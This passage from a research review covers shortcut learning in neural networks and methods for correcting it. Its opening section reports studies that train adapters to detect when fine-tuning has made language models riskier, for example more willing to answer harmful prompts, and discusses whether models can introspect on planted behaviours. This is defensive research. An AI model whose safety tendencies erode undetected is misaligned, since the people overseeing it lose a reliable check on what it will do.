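Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied habits that were not necessarily planted. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for various purposes. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so the researchers gave each model 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The change in category c was

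Δe = e(fine-tuned model, c) − e(base model, c)

where e is the average score. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a named category. A standard adapter transforms only the input to each layer. The researchers also designed one, called DAIA, that receives the base model's output and the change made by fine-tuning as two separate inputs.

The table shows how often each method gave the right direction of change. The probe is a classifier trained on the model's activations.

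| Method | Qwen3-14B, new models | Qwen3-14B, new models and categories | Gemma 3 12B, new models | Gemma 3 12B, new models and categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| No adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

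Both adapters did far better than the models without them, but those models did worse than random guessing. Always giving the most common answer is a fairer baseline. When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter did slightly worse than this baseline, while DAIA beat it by 8 points on Qwen and 1 point on Gemma. Adapters can therefore detect some unplanted changes, but not yet reliably.

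Yoshida and colleagues accept that, for classification alone, an adapter shows no clear practical advantage over a probe. An adapter can also describe a change in words, and its longer reports covered the measured changes more fully and precisely than the unassisted models' reports did. But the researchers always named the category in the question, so someone using this method to find a shortcut would have to suspect the cue first, as with TCAV.

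### Introspection or inference

*Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection in language models as access to facts about themselves that cannot be derived from their training data alone. By this standard, correctly reporting a planted habit usually does not count as introspection, because someone who read the fine-tuning examples could infer the same habit. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters achieve introspection in this sense. They think the adapters mostly bring out information that is already accessible, since even a very small adapter, confined to one layer, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

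Other experiments test whether models can predict their own behavior better than other models can. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models about their own outputs without letting them produce those outputs first. In one task, a model had to predict the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in a reply it had not yet written. In another, it had to predict the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. The researchers chose tasks on which different models give different answers, so that general knowledge would not be enough to predict them. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

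This is evidence that a model can use information about itself that outsiders lack, but the information may not help much in finding a shortcut. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict its own behaviour by running much the same calculation that would produce the answer. A sheep detector that could do this might correctly predict that it will report sheep in an empty field and still have no information about why.

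Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone cannot explain, and it must come from a representation of those states, not just from the states themselves. Adapters can meet the first condition, because model variants given the same question and the same adapter can still give different reports. Accurate reports cannot show that the second condition is met, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could be accurate without representing anything about them.

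They illustrated the problem with an earlier experiment in which models seemed to detect when researchers had added a concept to their activations. In some trials, Singh and colleagues left the activations unchanged and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B still often reported that someone had altered its activations, even when it could choose "textual manipulation" as an answer. The model may have detected only that something was unusual. These models had no adapter, so the result does not directly apply to adapters. But an adapter that detected only that a model had changed, and filled in the details from habits it had learned to describe, would make confident mistakes like those Kutsyk and Zieliński counted.

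However, a model trained on self-reports can learn to do more than imitate them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than that of the models they had learned to explain. This happened only when the explanations used for training stayed close enough to the trained models' behaviour.

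The distinction between introspection and inference matters for shortcuts because models trained on the same data can use different cues, as BERT and RoBERTa did. A suitable test would take two models trained on the same photographs, where only one model relies on grass, and ask both what they had learned. If the models inferred their answers from the data, both would give the same answer, so the answers could show which model relies on grass only if they were based on the models' weights.

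## Removing a shortcut once it is known

A developer can test an explanation by acting on it. If a heat map or a model's own report suggests that the model uses grass to recognize sheep, the developer can make the model rely less on grass and then measure its accuracy on groups where that cue is misleading, such as sheep indoors. Accuracy on those groups should rise if the explanation was right. Accuracy on the equivalent groups did rise when Marks and colleagues removed gender features from their profession classifier. A failed correction is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have been right but the method too weak.

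### What each method changes

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

min over w of max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here w is the network's weights, and the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. In the example of a thousand photographs, the grass rule has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%. A rule that used the animal and got 8% of every group wrong would have a higher average error but a much lower worst-group error.

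In practice, Group DRO trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose losses have been high so far. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, because models usually generalise worse to small groups. With C = 1, this adds 0.2 for a group of 25 photographs and about 0.05 for a group of 475. A network that has memorised the exceptions has a low training loss on every group, so Group DRO also needs a strong penalty on large network weights or early stopping.

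Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using a set with the same number of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the animal and that the last layer gives grass too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the set. With the thousand photographs, a developer could use only 25 from each group, or 100 in total.

"Right for the right reasons" uses a heat map during training. A person marks the regions of each picture that are irrelevant to the task, and the loss gains a penalty for any importance the model gives them. With a gradient map, the penalty is

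λ × Σ mᵢ × (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where mᵢ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, and λ sets the strength. This suits a tag in a corner better than a colour cast, which covers the object as well as the background.

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on a concept direction instead of on pixels, so the cue can overlap the object. The version called P-ClArC gives every input the same amount of the cue:

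h(a) = a − (a · v)v + (z · v)v

Here a is a layer's activations, v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activations of examples without the cue. In the earlier example, the activations were (2, 1), the grass direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the part along that direction had length 2. If pictures without grass average 0.5 along that direction, the method replaces 2 with 0.5, and the activations become (1.1, −0.2).

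Another version, RR-ClArC, retrains the model with a penalty on (∇f · v)², the square of the sensitivity that TCAV uses. Both versions fail if the direction v also represents the intended feature. To reduce that risk, researchers calculate v from examples within one class, such as pictures of sheep with and without grass.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited pictures to the training data. An image generator edits each picture until the model changes its answer, and a person judges whether the right answer has changed too. Suppose the generator replaces the grass under a sheep with a bare floor and the model switches to "no sheep". The person can still see the sheep, so the developer adds the edited picture to the training set with the label "sheep", which enlarges the group of sheep without grass. If the edit removed the sheep, the developer discards the picture. CFKD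 needs no group labels, and it can work even if the original data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, whereas Group DRO and DFR need examples from every group.

### Correction with eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared all of these methods except "right for the right reasons". They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on five image tasks, each with two classes.

| Task | Intended feature | Cue |
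|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background |
| Smiling | the person's expression | opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | hair colour | gender |
| Camelyon17 | cancer in a tissue sample | colour cast that differs between hospitals |
| Follicles | layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle |

Every task except Follicles had two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, one value of the cue appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images (used for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training), so a group that made up 2% of a class had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

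The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares classified every training image correctly and scored 97.5% on the validation images. On a test set with groups of equal size, it scored 51.1%, close to guessing, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. For symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network scored 99.0% in validation and 55.3% on the balanced test set.

The researchers then corrected each network. The table gives the average of the four groups' test accuracies before correction, in per cent, and the percentage points that each method added. Methods that need group labels received the true labels.

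| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 28.5 | 43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 21.1 | 27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
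| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Average gain | – | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 19.4 |

The three methods that use explanations (the two versions of ClArC, and CFKD) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD came first in six of the nine settings. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy. Average worst-group accuracy over the nine settings rose from 22% to 36% with DFR, 48% with Group DRO or P-ClArC, 61% with RR-ClArC and 63% with CFKD.

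Delzer and Bender knew the cue in every setting, so the table also shows that a failed correction is weak evidence against a suspected cue. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD brought no improvement and RR-ClArC made the network slightly worse, while the other three methods each gained about six points. On the Blond tasks, only CFKD gained more than 2.4 points. A developer who had tried only one of the weaker methods on those tasks might have wrongly concluded that gender was not the cue.

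The researchers could not find out why CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but only a specialist can judge whether an edit has added or removed cancer.

### Why the ranking may not hold elsewhere

The small datasets especially disadvantaged DFR. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender could not set any aside without shrinking the training set for every method, so they used 32 training images, eight from each group. In most settings the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error for the retraining to reduce. DFR did best on Follicles, where it gained 10.2 points. There it had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO had a similar problem, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already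 trained, whereas it is usually used from the start of training. Earlier studies in which both methods did well had hundreds of examples in the small groups.

CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because the researchers replaced its human judge with a model trained on a version of the data with equal groups. That model's training data contained more exceptions than the data available to the methods under test, and its judgments passed some of that information on to CFKD. A person with the right expertise could do the same job, but would have to judge four edits for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 per setting for most tasks.

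The comparison also relied on true group labels, which are often unavailable in practice. Delzer and Bender repeated it with labels inferred by SpRAy, the method that clusters similar heat maps. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine settings, and the researchers mostly had to draw the clusters by hand. In symmetric Smiling, they put 30 images into a group that really had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. SpRAy sometimes found other patterns, grouping some tissue images by a black bar across the picture and the portraits by background colour. Both patterns may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels with which to check.

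Poor labels did more damage to the choice of a final model than to training. With two validation images in a small group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bad model can easily look perfect. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling, accuracy was 57.0% with inferred labels and 68.7% with true ones. One of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores would have almost matched the result with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to a different choice. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with inferred labels scored 68.8%, worse than no correction. Methods with many settings to tune, such as both versions of ClArC, are most prone to this problem because they produce more candidates that can score well in validation by luck.

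Some differences in the table are probably due to chance too. On symmetric Squares, the inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones, but RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with the inferred labels and 79.6% with the true ones. The study also used only one uncorrected network per setting. The large gaps between CFKD and DFR are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points may be.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

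Each of these tasks had one known cue, whereas a real photograph of sheep may contain several, such as grass, a fence and a sheepdog. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset with two cues to see what happens when a developer corrects only one. The task was to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The researchers pasted each car onto a background and put an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images.

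Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on data like the training set. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading, depending on which cue's labels the researchers gave Group DRO.

| Labels given to Group DRO | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
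| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for one cue, the model relied less on that cue but more than twice as much on the other. These partial corrections still helped somewhat in the hardest case, where both cues were misleading. Labels for both cues helped far more but lowered accuracy on typical data to 91.6%. DFR showed the same pattern more weakly. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* also found that Group DRO can fail depending on how the groups are defined.

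Some methods don't need labels marking which examples are exceptions to a shortcut. They guess from the mistakes of a briefly trained model. Li and colleagues found that the result depended on how long that model had trained. After one pass through the data, its answers mostly followed the background. EIIL, one of these methods, then cut the drop in accuracy from a misleading background to 4.2 points but raised the drop from a misleading object to 24.7. After two passes, the model had begun to rely more on the object, and the drops were 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object.

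Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose a model must produce the number 2 from one intended feature and two shortcut cues, all equal to 1, and training finds the solution with the smallest weights. Each input then gets a weight of 2/3. If the developer removes one cue, the weights of the other two inputs must add up to 2, so each rises to 1. The model becomes more sensitive to the intended feature, but also to the remaining cue.

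Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer of such a network on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points before this retraining and by 36 after it. This is weak evidence that the retraining strengthened the watermark shortcut, because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons and the six-point difference is three pictures. The pictures of cars are better evidence because the researchers controlled both cues.

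Their own remedy trains several last layers, each on pictures with one kind of edit, such as a swapped background. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On the cars, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was and 5.9 when both were. But the developer has to know every cue in advance and have a way to edit it, so an explanation that identifies only one of several cues could still lead to a bad correction.

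### Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy

A cue can be useful evidence when the intended feature is hard to see, as grass is when mist hides the sheep, and removing it then lowers accuracy. Khani and Liang proved that removing a cue can lower accuracy even when the intended features completely determine the answer.

In a simple case, the right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the intended features, and the cue is s = z₁ + z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it gives no evidence about the effect of z₂. Again, training finds the smallest weights that fit. Without the cue, the model learns 2z₁. With the cue, it learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + z₂. For a new example where both features are 1, the right answer is 4, and the model gives 3 with the cue and 2 without it.

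The cue helped because it happened to depend on z₂ in the same direction as the answer. If the cue had been s = z₁ − z₂, the model with the cue would have given 1, and removing the cue would have helped. Which model is better therefore depends on the examples they are later given. Khani and Liang also proved that a balanced dataset, in which the cue is equally common with every label, does not guarantee that a model will ignore the cue or that removing the cue will reduce the error.

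These proofs concern linear regression, but the researchers found similar effects in neural networks. The Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which a network had to tell whether the person in a celebrity portrait was wearing lipstick. The network received the picture and, as a separate input, whether the person wore earrings. Its accuracy was about 82%, and removing the earrings input lowered it by one point. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings, or neither, but rose substantially for people who wore only one. For people with earrings but no lipstick, it had been 33% before the removal.

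Removing the input lowered accuracy by one point but protected the model from a much larger loss. When Khani and Liang left the input in and reversed its value at test time, overall accuracy fell by about 17 points. A developer who judged the correction only by average accuracy would have rejected it. The researchers also recovered the accuracy lost by removing the input through robust self-training, which uses additional unlabelled examples, while the model stayed insensitive to the cue.

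### Correcting vision-language models

Researchers have begun to apply corrections to larger models that answer questions about pictures. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* measured how often models reported an object when the picture showed only its usual surroundings, and tried to stop them from doing so.

The method sorts pictures into a retain set and a forget set. For sheep, the retain set could contain sheep away from pasture, and the forget set could contain empty pastures paired with the wrong answer "yes" to "Is there a sheep in the image?". Training then minimises

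L_retain + λ × L_forget

L_retain is low when the model gives the right answers on the retain set, and L_forget is low when "yes" has become unlikely on the forget set. The most successful version compares the current probability of "yes" with the original model's, so training pushes the probability down less strongly once it is well below its original value. Training adjusts only an adapter and, in two of the three models, the part that passes information from the picture to the language model.

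The table compares accuracy before and after on held-out pictures, with four groups defined by whether the object and its usual context were present.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 77.5% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 62.7% | 82.9% | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 77.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% |

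The researchers built these test pictures in the same way as the training sets, which probably makes the method look better than it is. But the models also improved on Causal-HalBench, which other researchers made. Each model's rate of reporting absent objects there fell by more than 60%, to 3.2% for LLaVA, 1.2% for Qwen3-VL and 4.3% for Qwen3.5. When pictures showed only an object's usual surroundings, the unmodified model reported the object more than half the time. Training cut that rate to between 12% and 23%, depending on which of the three ways of building the sets was used.

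The researchers checked for side effects by counting the answers that changed. On 2,400 questions from a benchmark of spurious cues, the correction fixed 464 of LLaVA's wrong answers and introduced 18 new mistakes. These mistakes mostly involved small, distant or partly hidden objects, where the surroundings can be useful evidence. The counts imply an accuracy of 78.3%, but the paper elsewhere gives 71.9% for the same model and benchmark, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

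The same study corrected CLIP on Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, which allows a comparison with Group DRO on a standard dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Unlearning | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Unlearning lost much less average accuracy than Group DRO and did better on the worst group. But it needs software that can find the object, remove it or recognise its usual surroundings, and the researchers expect unlearning to work less well when object and background are hard to separate.
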